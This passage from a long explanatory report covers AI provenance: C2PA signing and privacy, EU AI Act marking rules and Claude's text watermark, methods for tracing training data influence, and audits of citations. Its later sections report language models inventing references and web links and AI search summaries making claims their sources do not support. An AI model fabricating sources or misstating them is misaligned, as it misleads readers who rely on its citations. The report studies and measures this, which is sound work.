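Even without names, somebody who collected hundreds of files by one photographer could combine their times, places and device identifiers into a record of the photographer's movements. WITNESS warns that a government could require journalists to register their identities before publishing with a credential, again without changing the standard. Checking a file may also create a record of who looked at it.

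C2PA's harms modelling considers such harms, including those to journalists and human rights defenders. The core specification no longer sets out how to express a person's identity. The Creator Assertions Working Group's identity extension, which the filmmaker's scenario uses, does that instead. The World Privacy Forum observes that companies implementing the standard can override C2PA's privacy guidance.

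Engineers can limit what a signature reveals about the signer. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each photograph, so nobody can link two pictures by their keys. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) discusses options from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In one example, a photographer wants to show that a news agency employs her without revealing her name, even to the agency, because a court might force the agency to identify her. These designs hide who signed a file while still showing that the signer is trustworthy, but they don't help if the photographer's software writes her name into the signed statements.

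### The EU's marking duty

Companies now have a legal reason to attach provenance records that they previously attached by choice. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), published by the Polish iMagazine, reported that the requirement applied to new systems from 2 August 2026 and that providers of older ones had until 2 December. Those who use AI to make deepfakes, or to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must also visibly label the result, with some exceptions.

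The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Six independent experts drafted it after consulting more than 187 participants. An earlier survey cited by Nemecek and colleagues found that 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% followed labelling standards like C2PA's.

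The duty covers text, where signed metadata work badly because copying a paragraph out of a document leaves the metadata behind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed the code. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the EU from 2 August watermark their text and, where supported, attach signed provenance metadata to their files. Both marks apply worldwide.

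The text watermark is a secret statistical pattern in word choice. When several words would do, the pattern slightly favours some of them, and a detector that knows the pattern measures how closely a passage follows it. Short or factual passages offer few such choices and therefore little evidence. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* that the mark survives copying and some editing but may fail on such passages. Critics argue that steering word choice must make the writing worse, but Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replies in Uuk's newsletter that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the threshold discussed with providers was 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

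The mark also covers text that Claude only proofread, translated or formatted (Axios, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, 2026). *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Act exempts proofreading and in some cases lets a publisher run a wholly AI-written article without a visible label. A detected mark therefore shows that Claude probably processed the text, but not who wrote it.

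A text watermark gives an auditor of training data much less information than a manifest does. Anthropic's watermark carries no information about the user or the conversation, which answers the privacy objection but also means the text can't be traced to either. The watermark might help a dataset builder filter machine-generated text out of a corpus, but it cannot show which documents the model was trained on.

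### Signed records for datasets and models

An auditor may need to check a dataset's manifest many years after it was signed, and the Arizona picture failed validation within a year. Besides attaching a time-stamp, the university could archive its manifest with a validation report made while the certificate was in force. The auditor would then have evidence that the signature was once valid, even if current software rejects it.

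Somebody can replace a time-stamp, so a developer who wants to prove that its data list existed before a training run needs another record of the date. Before training begins, the developer could deposit the hash of the manifest with an independent archive, where neither it nor an attacker could secretly change the hash.

Excluded regions are a problem for model files as well as photographs. Model files often contain descriptive fields, such as a name and licence, next to the parameters. If the signer left those fields out of the hash, somebody could change the licence and the manifest would still be valid. Publishing an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the complete file makes such changes detectable. Auditors should also record which validator they used, its version and its trust list, since another validator may give a different result for the same file.

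The privacy objection is weaker for datasets because the signer is usually an organisation, but the contents may still identify people. If the phonetics group had recorded its speakers on equipment that signs every file, the time and place in each manifest could identify someone from a small coastal village. The group would do better to strip those details and sign the collection as a whole.

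## Which sources shaped a model: inclusion, matching and influence

Even from a complete chain of signed manifests, the university could not tell whether its recordings affected the model. Finding out requires distinguishing inclusion, matching and influence, which people often confuse. A document is included if it was in the training data. It matches an answer if a run of words in the answer also appears in the document. It has influence if the model would behave differently had the developer left it out or weighted it differently. A document can be included without matching an answer, and it can match an answer without having influenced the model.

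Most documents included in a model's training data never produce a match in its output. *Mimir* (2026), a paper on a small language model, describes a search of the model's output for text from 141 million training documents. Even when prompted with the openings of training documents, the model reproduced 50 or more consecutive tokens verbatim from only 847 documents, about one in 166,000.

Inclusion may also have very little effect. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted thousands of documents once each into the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. On average, the model then gave each token of an inserted document about 2% more probability. In one case in seven, the inserted document gained less probability than a similar document the researchers had held back.

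A match does not even prove inclusion. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) collected 1,000 passages that a model could complete word for word, removed every verbatim occurrence from the training data, and trained the model again. The retrained model could still complete a significant share of them. Many passages that models complete this way are software licences, which circulate in slightly different versions, so near copies left in the data may have been enough.

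If a sentence from a licence appears in thousands of training documents, it matches all of them, but removing any one document would hardly affect the model's ability to produce the sentence.

### How OLMoTrace finds matches

The Allen Institute for AI offers a public tool that searches the training data of its OLMo models for the wording of their answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool searches all 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens) of the largest OLMo 2 model within seconds.

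The speed comes from an index prepared in advance. Software lists every position in the corpus and sorts the positions by the text that follows them, as a dictionary sorts words. It can then find any phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about forty halvings for a corpus of this size. When a model has produced an answer, the tool works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest spans of the answer that appear verbatim in the corpus. For each position in the answer, it looks up all the text from there to the end. The corpus rarely contains that whole text, but one of the two entries next to where it would belong shares the longest possible opening with it, so a single lookup is enough. The tool drops spans that lie inside longer ones, run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
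2. It multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These spans tend to be long or to contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span. If more than ten contain the span, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and merges passages that come from the same document.
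5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the user's question and the whole answer, giving more weight to rare words. Search engines have long used this score, which is called BM25.

The user sees the answer with the matching spans highlighted, next to the documents that contain them. Most pretraining documents include the URL of the original web page. In tests on 98 conversations, the search took 4.5 seconds on average. A language model rated the relevance of the first document at 1.82 out of 3 and of the first five at 1.50, so the list often includes documents barely related to the answer.

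Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents OLMoTrace returns as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work, nevertheless labels OLMoTrace results "Influential Samples", which implies that the documents caused the answer. Liu and colleagues chose word overlap partly because they assumed that overlapping documents are likely to be influential, but they did not test that assumption.

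Matches may also miss the most important part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on answers to moral questions in several languages. In every language, little of the text matched the training data, and most matches were in the reasoning around the judgement, with few in the judgement itself.

### Tracing code when the names have changed

Exact matching works badly for code, because programmers and models often keep a program's structure and rename its variables. Gurioli and colleagues built a tracer that tolerates renaming. It uses winnowing, an established method for detecting copied code. Winnowing strips out spaces and comments, hashes every overlapping string of five characters, and keeps the smallest hash in each run of four hashes as a fingerprint of the file. Two files are similar if they share a large proportion of their fingerprints, and renaming a variable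 changes only the fingerprints of strings that overlap its name.

Comparing a fragment's fingerprints with those of billions of files would take too long. A neural network therefore converts each piece of code into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that a fragment's numbers are close to those of the file it came from. A database finds the 100 closest files, and winnowing then ranks them.

To test this, the team cut fragments from files in The Stack v2, replaced some of the recurring words with random strings, and searched for the source of each fragment among 100,000 files. Each search scores 100 if the right file ranks first, 50 if it ranks second, 33 if third, and so on, and a method's score is the average.

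| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Winnowing alone | Two-stage tracer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| 30 tokens (about 4 lines) | 39.2 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens (about 6 lines) | 44.3 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens (about 31 lines) | 67.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace did best only on fragments too short to contain many renamed variables. In longer ones, each new name breaks the verbatim span, and the short pieces left occur in many files. The comparison may favour the two-stage tracer slightly, because OLMoTrace searched for renamed fragments, whereas the tracer's scores appear to come from a mixture in which about half the fragments were unchanged. That probably explains little of the gap, since the tracer's average score fell by only four points when the team raised the chance of replacing each recurring word from 10% to 60%.

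A harder problem is that the fragments came from real files, so each had one correct source, while code written by a model may draw on many. The team left out code with added or rewritten lines because it may have no single source.

The paper also suggests attaching identifiers to the results, though the team did not test this. Each file in The Stack v2 comes with SWHIDs for its content and for the directory, revision and snapshot it came from, along with the repository's name, the commit dates and the licences that scanning software detected. A tracer could therefore return a project, an author and a licence with each match. The content identifier alone would not be enough, because identical files share one SWHID across all projects, as *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) explains. The revision identifier narrows the search to one project, but somebody may have copied the file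 into that project from elsewhere.

### How influence functions work

Measuring influence directly would mean training the model again without the document and comparing the two models. That takes a full training run per document. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

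influence of z on q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training document and q is the output to explain. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient g(z) lists how fast the loss on z rises as each parameter increases, and g(q) does the same for q. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Where the loss is flat, one document can move a parameter a long way, and multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this. A positive score means training on z made the model better at predicting q. Dividing the score by the number of training documents estimates how much the loss on q would have risen if the developer had left z out.

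For example, suppose a model with a single parameter θ predicts how long speakers of the harbour dialect hold a certain vowel, in hundredths of a second. Its loss on a recording with vowel length x is (θ − x)²/2. Training on four recordings with vowel lengths 12, 14, 14 and 20 gives θ = 15, their average, and H is 1. The output to explain is a vowel length of 18.

- The gradient for the output is 15 − 18 = −3.
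- The gradient for the longest recording is 15 − 20 = −5.
- The influence score is (−3) × (−5) = 15, so removing that recording should raise the loss by 15/4 = 3.75.

Retraining without the recording gives θ = 13.33, and the loss rises from 4.5 to 10.89, an increase of 6.39. The estimate has the right sign but is too low, because the formula assumes a small change to the data and this change removes a quarter of it.

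If the corpus instead holds a hundred copies of each recording, θ is still 15. Removing one copy of the longest recording should raise the loss by 15/400, or 0.0375, and retraining gives 0.0377. The estimate is now very accurate, and the effect of one copy is tiny. But removing all hundred copies would again raise the loss by 6.39, while their individual scores add up to only 3.75. An auditor who scores copies one at a time could therefore conclude that a text had almost no influence on a model that depends on it.

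This is much harder for real models. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers use approximations, which still take a lot of computation. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, needed about an hour on 16 older graphics processors to score 100,000 documents for one answer from OLMo 2 1B. They estimate that scoring a billion documents for 1,000 answers would take 20 days on 1,024 recent processors. The corpus behind OLMoTrace has three times as many documents.

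The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training earlier, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that the usual mathematical fixes change what the score measures. Even retraining is an imperfect standard, because two runs on the same data differ by chance.

### What influence scores capture

Sindlinger and colleagues also tested whether high scores go to documents with the right content. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained a second model on the same data without the sentences that contained the pattern. They kept only the test sentences that the first model handled correctly and the second did not, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. They then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences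 for each test sentence contained the pattern.

With the best influence method, up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". A plain BM25 search scored 100% on reflexives but did no better than the best influence method on the other patterns. Some sentences without the pattern were still relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

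Facts were harder to trace. When the team looked for the sentences that had taught a model trained on Wikipedia a fact such as the capital of France, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences named both the city and the country, and another 66% named just one. Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, partly because of how the team scaled the scores. An author's clear statement of the fact might therefore rank below such a fragment.

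A model can also reproduce facts whose sources were removed from its corpus. The Wikipedia model reproduced about 660 of the facts that its corpus covered well. A second model, trained without the sentences that named both halves of those facts, still reproduced about 400 of the 660. The filters may have missed some sentences, and a model can sometimes get a fact right from related ones. If the university had its paper removed from a corpus, a new model might still reproduce much of the information in the paper.

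### How far attribution methods agree

The best evidence on whether matching can stand in for influence comes from Anders and colleagues, who ranked 100,000 documents by BM25 and by influence for 100 answers from each model. On OLMo 2 1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11 documents on average. That is far more than the 0.1 expected by chance, but the methods still disagree on most of each list. For a question about opening locked doors, the third-best BM25 match was an irrelevant document about Scrum, a way of managing software projects, which ranked 9,772nd by influence. Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to find candidates and influence to re-rank them. In their test, however, BM25 only weakly separated the most influential documents from random ones, so it would probably miss many of them.

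*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models. It grouped the methods by whether they use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) or shared words. Methods agreed moderately well within a group but little across groups, and the rankings from gradients and from embeddings were practically unrelated. The pattern held across models of different families and sizes.

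So the choice of method can decide the result of an audit. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A developer and a publisher who want to use an audit to settle a dispute should agree on the method before anyone runs it.

Another family of methods follows the training run step by step instead of looking only at the final model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with what happened when they really left a document out of one step, and identified three sources of error:

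- The formula may not match the actual training. Most existing methods assume a simple training algorithm called SGD, while developers nearly always use a more complex one, AdamW.
- The formula replaces curves with straight lines at every step. The error grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and with the number of steps still to come.
- Rounding and chip timing add some noise, as in any training run. This error was small.

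Correcting the first error roughly doubled the accuracy of the estimates on Llama 3.2 1B, an open model that the team fine-tuned. Their rank correlation with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking, rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The second error remains and builds up over the rest of training, so estimates are likely to be worst for documents that a model saw early in a long pretraining run. These methods also need the order of the data and the learning rate at each step, which an auditor can get only if the developer logged them.

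Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, add that estimating the effect of removing a document does not tell us the effect of changing its weight or replacing part of the mixture, and vice versa. They discuss a 2025 experiment where Zachary Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find the documents behind a model's toxic language. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model worse overall. Besides toxic passages, the scores had picked out common function words and stray tokens in harmless text.

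### Testing for inclusion when the data is secret

All the methods described so far need the training data, which most developers do not publish. Membership inference tries to determine from the model alone whether a document was in its training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Earlier tests often compared documents from before and after a model's training cut-off, which differ in topic and style as well as in whether they were included.

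Banaei and colleagues avoided this problem. They reran the official 50-billion-token middle stage of OLMo 2 1B's training and inserted one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The model the Allen Institute had released from the same stage was trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it served as an exact comparison. An auditor will normally have a less exact comparison, and the results depend heavily on which one is used. The table gives the chance that an inserted document scores higher than one left out, where 0.5 is random guessing, and the number of matched pairs a test needs to detect a whole collection 80% of the time.

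| What the auditor can compare the model with | Single documents | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 to 0.57 | Not reported |
| A public version from before this stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| A model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The exact run without the documents | 0.77 | 13 |

For single documents, even the exact comparison is weak evidence. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the documents left out, it detects 3.8% of those inserted. If an auditor checked 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the data, the test would flag about 8 of the 200 and about 1,000 of the others, so more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

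Repetition makes detection much easier. The test caught about 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. Each figure comes from only about 100 pairs. The trace of a document seen early in the stage faded to about a fifth of its peak by the end, while later fine-tuning removed only about a tenth of the average effect.

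The collection test looks promising for the university, which has many transcripts, but it can mislead without comparable transcripts that the university never published. In the experiment, arXiv papers outside the training data also became easier to predict, because the model had been trained on similar papers. This effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of including a particular paper. A model trained on other corpora of the same dialect might therefore appear to have been trained on the university's. Even a sound positive result could not show under which licence the developer obtained the transcripts, because the student's copy and the original contain the same words.

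The auditor also needs the probability that the model gives each token, and ideally a closely related model to compare with. Both are easiest to get for open models. For a closed model with no published relatives, the remaining tests perform close to chance.

### Models as sources of other models

Much of what shapes a new model now comes from older models, through fine-tuning, merging or distillation, rather than from documents.

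*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reconstructed family trees of models on Hugging Face from the "base_model" field, where owners can name a parent model. One tree includes 147 models descended from IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. In these trees, descendants of models with restrictive commercial licences tend to have more permissive licences, and model cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates in later generations.

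The field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (2026), which counts 2.9 million model repositories on the site, cites a finding that more than 60% of models document no parent. Auditors can recover some of the missing links. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that some owners name the parent only in the model card's header, while for others the name appears only in a configuration file, so an auditor should check both.

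When models' parameters are public, software can also compare them for signs of shared ancestry. According to *modelDNA*, at least ten papers since 2024 describe such signs that survive fine-tuning, merging or compression. Its own tool gives a probability for each kind of relationship, but no answer when the evidence is weak, because a false accusation is worse than a missed link. Tools like this let an auditor check whether one model derives from another much more reliably than whether a model was trained on a particular document.

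Comparing parameters does not help identify a model trained on another model's output. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the model ecosystem, counts a model as derived only if it inherits another's parameters, which distilled models usually do not. The relationship is then missing from model family trees unless the developer discloses it.

Detecting distillation from the outside is possible under favourable conditions. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found it quite difficult to tell whether a model had learned from a given teacher by examining that model alone, but easier when an earlier version was available for comparison. Even then, the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. According to *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), some methods always name one of the candidates, so they are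 wrong whenever the real teacher is not among them.

A watermark can help trace a student model to its teacher if the teacher's owner added one beforehand. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 40,000 texts from a watermarked teacher. The detector flagged about 80% of the student's texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from students of an unmarked teacher. The study used its own watermark design, so the result may not apply to the watermarks commercial providers now use.

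The most direct evidence is often in the teacher's records. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes an audit in which the teacher's owner searches its logs for questions that the suspected developer asked and passes them to an auditor, who tests both models on them. The owner is usually the accuser, so the auditor would need a way to check that the logs are genuine.

Suppose the developer in the invented case had asked a closed model to write 10,000 questions and answers about the dialect, and had trained on those instead of the recordings. The closed model might have learned about the dialect from the university's transcripts. An honest developer could record the closed model's name, its version and the dates of the requests, and publish a hash of the text received, but could not record the sources behind that text, because only the closed model's owner knows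 what the model was trained on. A search of the developer's data would find the synthetic answers but not any transcripts behind them, which would be in a corpus that only the owner's company can search.

### What an identifier adds to a match

After finding a match, an auditor still has to identify whose text it is. If OLMoTrace finds a sentence from one of the university's transcripts, it gives the user a web address, which may be for the student's page. A DOI stored with the document would lead to the original corpus and its licence. For public code, a SWHID for the revision could lead to a project and its authors.

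Sometimes an auditor needs to know only a source's name and licence. The developer's claim that all its fine-tuning data permit commercial use is false if the data included one recording with a non-commercial licence, whether or not that recording changed the model. Matlin and colleagues make the related point that a document's contribution to a model never confers permission to train on it. This holds even when the contribution is negligible.

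Identifiers are a poor guide for dividing royalties among authors by how much their work shaped a model. One DOI covers the university's 1,240 recordings, while a news article on ten websites may have ten addresses. Paying per identifier would reward whoever splits their work into the most pieces, and paying per match would favour widely copied text. Paying by influence would be fairer in principle, but the choice among the twelve methods that Schoenegger and Roth compared would often change who gets paid.

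## Checking the sources a model cites

Tracing an answer back to the documents that shaped it is slow and uncertain, but many answers already include a citation. In the Harbour Speech Corpus example, the model describes the dialect's vowels and cites the phonetics group's paper. A reader who wants to rely on that citation needs to settle four questions, and a DOI helps with only some of them.

| Question | What a DOI contributes | In the invented case |
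|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | A lookup shows whether anyone registered the DOI | The DOI leads to a landing page |
| Does the citation describe it correctly? | Software can compare the registered authors, title and year with the citation | The names and title match |
| Does it support the statement? | A way to find the text, which somebody must then read | The paper does report vowel lengths |
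| Did the model use it? | Nothing | The model may have learned the facts from a web page |

The last two questions correspond to two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports a statement, whether or not the model learned from it. Contributive attribution identifies a source that caused the model to produce the statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) defines a citation as faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. A model can instead answer from its parameters and then add a reference that happens to fit.

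Someone who only wants to know how long the vowels are needs corroboration, but the university needs evidence of contribution because it wants credit for its recordings.

### References that do not exist

A hallucinated reference is one that a model has invented, or has garbled so badly that it describes no real work. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a test set for software that detects them. Of its 2,526 bibliography entries, 1,036 are valid and the rest contain one of 14 types of error. The researchers made most of the faulty entries by altering real ones or having a language model invent them, and collected 108 from published papers. The easy types include a made-up DOI and a future publication date. Harder ones include a real DOI attached to the description of a different paper, and a title that differs from a real one by a word or two.

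The simplest check is to look up each DOI at doi.org. On the main public part of the test set, this caught 21.8% of the faulty entries and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the valid ones. It caught so few because most error types leave the DOI working or do not involve one. Only 46% of the valid entries have a DOI, so most real references cannot be checked this way.

Kim and colleagues also asked twelve language models to judge each entry without searching. The results for some of them, and for one model with access to databases, were:

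| Method | Faulty entries caught | Valid entries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

GPT-5.1 flagged more entries when it could search, because it tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match. Each database covers only part of the literature, so real papers are often missing from one of them. GPT-5.1 also wrongly flagged 75.9% of valid papers from 2024 and 2025. Rewording the instructions changed the same model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so the exact percentages matter less than the spread.

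The best result came from a rule-based checker that used a language model with search tools for entries the rules could not settle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the checker caught 99.0% of the faulty entries and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. Kim and colleagues built the checker alongside the test set and treat this result as an upper bound.

The ranking also depends on what counts as hallucinated. If a real paper cited with the wrong conference does not count, the rule-based checker alone ranks above the combination. A reader checking a model's answer would probably not count it either, since a wrong conference name rarely prevents anyone from finding the paper.

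### How a rate of 17% became 0.14%

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of language model research did not lead to any source. In November, İlter withdrew the figure in a second version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), after a reader asked how it was consistent with the paper's breakdown of errors.

The fault was mostly in the software. It read the references from PDF text, which often loses the spaces between words. When a DOI ran into the text after it, the software treated the whole string as the DOI, looked it up and got an error. Of the 154 references it labelled as broken links, 116 had extra text attached and another 33 were missing their endings. It also treated fragments of tables and captions as references, and extracted nothing from 16 of the papers.

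For the second audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' source files, which yielded 9,281 references instead of 5,514. Software searched for each one in the DOI system, arXiv, Crossref and OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, and never treated a failed query as evidence that a work did not exist. İlter then reviewed the 326 doubtful cases, which left 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that the audit could check, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the first version's 939 "phantoms", most of which were real works.

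Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. Two of the nine carried a correct arXiv identifier. One of these gave the identifier of a real paper, Self-Refine, but invented the authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Looking up the identifier in such a reference finds a real paper, so the reference appears to be genuine. Software could detect both of these references by comparing the full author list in the citation with the one registered under the identifier. İlter's software searched for each paper by title and compared only the first three authors, which flagged two of the nine chimeric references. Five of the others had titles so altered that the search did not find the real paper.

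A real work can also fail the lookup. The ACM, a publisher of computing research, displays some unregistered identifiers that look like DOIs but don't resolve. In 30 of the references, a real work had another work's identifier.

The 0.14% rate is also uncertain. İlter judged the doubtful cases with help from an AI assistant and without a second reviewer, and could not resolve four of them. If all four are fabrications, the rate is 0.19%. Eleven of the 13 fabrications came from two papers, so another sample of 50 surveys might contain none or several times as many.

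### What happens when fabrications are rare

Suppose a publisher looks up the DOIs in 100,000 references, of which 144 are fabrications, the rate in İlter's sample. With the error rates from HALLMARK:

- the lookup flags 0.218 × 144, or about 31 of the fabricated references
- it also flags 0.043 × 99,856, or about 4,300 of the valid ones

Only about one flag in 140 would be correct, and 113 of the 144 fabrications would go undetected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 132 of the fabrications but wrongly flag 16,000 valid references. Even the combined checker would wrongly flag about 3,700. For at least half of its flags to be correct, a checker that caught every fabrication could flag no more than 144 valid references, or 0.14% of them.

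The rates come from different corpora, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. HALLMARK's errors are mostly artificial, and real fabrications may include invented DOIs more or less often than they do. Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a higher base rate. If 2% of references were hallucinated, only about 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be correct, and that was the best result among the methods they had not built.

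Audits of real papers show the same effect. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers 17,842 papers from the language technology conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Software extracted the references, selected those that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, and searched four databases for their titles. It flagged references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked by hand and found at least one hallucinated reference in 295 of these papers.

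The rise over time is harder to attribute to the software. Sakai and colleagues found 20 papers with at least one hallucinated reference in 2024 and 275 in 2025, while the total number of papers grew by less than half. They stopped checking each paper after finding one hallucinated reference, so they did not count how many there were in total. Several flagged references in one paper are much stronger evidence than one. Of the 77 papers with four or more flagged references, 59 contained a hallucination, which fits the clustering in İlter's surveys.

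### Why title matching makes both kinds of mistake

Most of these checkers score the similarity of two titles by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer title, and subtracting the result from 1. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026), a free checking tool, first removes spaces, punctuation and capitalization.

Suppose the phonetics group's paper is "Vowel length in a coastal dialect", which has 28 letters, and a model invents "Vowel length in coastal dialects". Two changes turn one into the other, so the similarity is 1 − 2/28, or 0.93, and the invented title passes the 0.9 threshold that Sakai and colleagues used. If the database lists the real paper with its subtitle, "evidence from forty speakers", which adds 25 letters, the similarity of the correct citation falls to 1 − 25/53, or 0.53, and the software flags it. İlter's software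 avoided the second mistake by also comparing the parts of a title separately.

CheckIfExist also compares the authors listed in Crossref, OpenAlex and the Semantic Scholar index when the first match is weak or shows a discrepancy. It treats an author missing from any of the three as possibly invented. Consulting several databases is sensible because none is complete, but under this rule a gap in just one of them is enough to flag a real author.

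Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested CheckIfExist and four other tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Thirty-three of the references had problems, including wrong details and invented works.

| Tool | Problems caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
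| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool flagged more than a quarter of the real references. The sample is small and comes from three documents. The tools also often misread references in PDFs, as İlter's first audit did.

The databases also contain errors. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 symposium on computing education, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references whose listed authors seemed not to match the ACM's records. In 229 of them, the reference printed in the paper was correct and the ACM's stored copy was wrong. They also found fabrications, which rose at that symposium from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

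Larger audits differ on how common fabrication is, partly because of identifiers. Badalova and Mayr compare two. One, in *The Lancet*, checked 97.1 million references with a DOI or PubMed number in biomedical papers from the PubMed Central archive and found 4,046 fabrications, about one in 24,000. The other estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central papers in 2025 were hallucinations, about one in 370. This estimate is the share of titles that matched nothing in the databases, minus the share that failed to match before language models came into use. The first audit missed fabrications without an identifier, while the second may have included real works that the databases do not cover. The audits also cover different periods, but both found a sharp increase in fabrication.

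### Web addresses that lead nowhere

AI search products mostly cite web addresses, which have no registry to consult. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten commercial systems, most of them from 2025, and found that between 5% and 18% did not work. They counted a broken link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page from any date. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of all the links were invented.

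The archive misses some pages, so an invented address can look the same as the address of an obscure dead page. Even so, the archive had no record of any of the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models, which suggests that the models invented them. OpenAI's deep research agent, which reads many pages before writing a long report, had more dead links than those four, but about two-thirds of its dead links had once worked.

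Invented links are the easiest citation error to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each link and let them correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the other two. Between a tenth and a fifth of the links in the final answers remained unclassified, mostly because websites block automated requests.

### Whether the page supports the claim

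Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above the search results, with links to sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of them in March and April 2026. They used a language model to split the text into 98,020 single claims and to compare each one with the pages that the overview cited. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims:

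- for 7.0%, the researchers found nothing about the claim in the pages
- for 2.7%, the pages contradicted it
- for 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted one another

One overview contradicted its source by stating that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to the cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Human reviewers agreed with the model's verdict on 98 of 100 claims. The largest group is the least certain because the researchers could not read cited pages on social media, so a claim supported only by a video would count as unsupported. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram together supplied about 13% of the citations.

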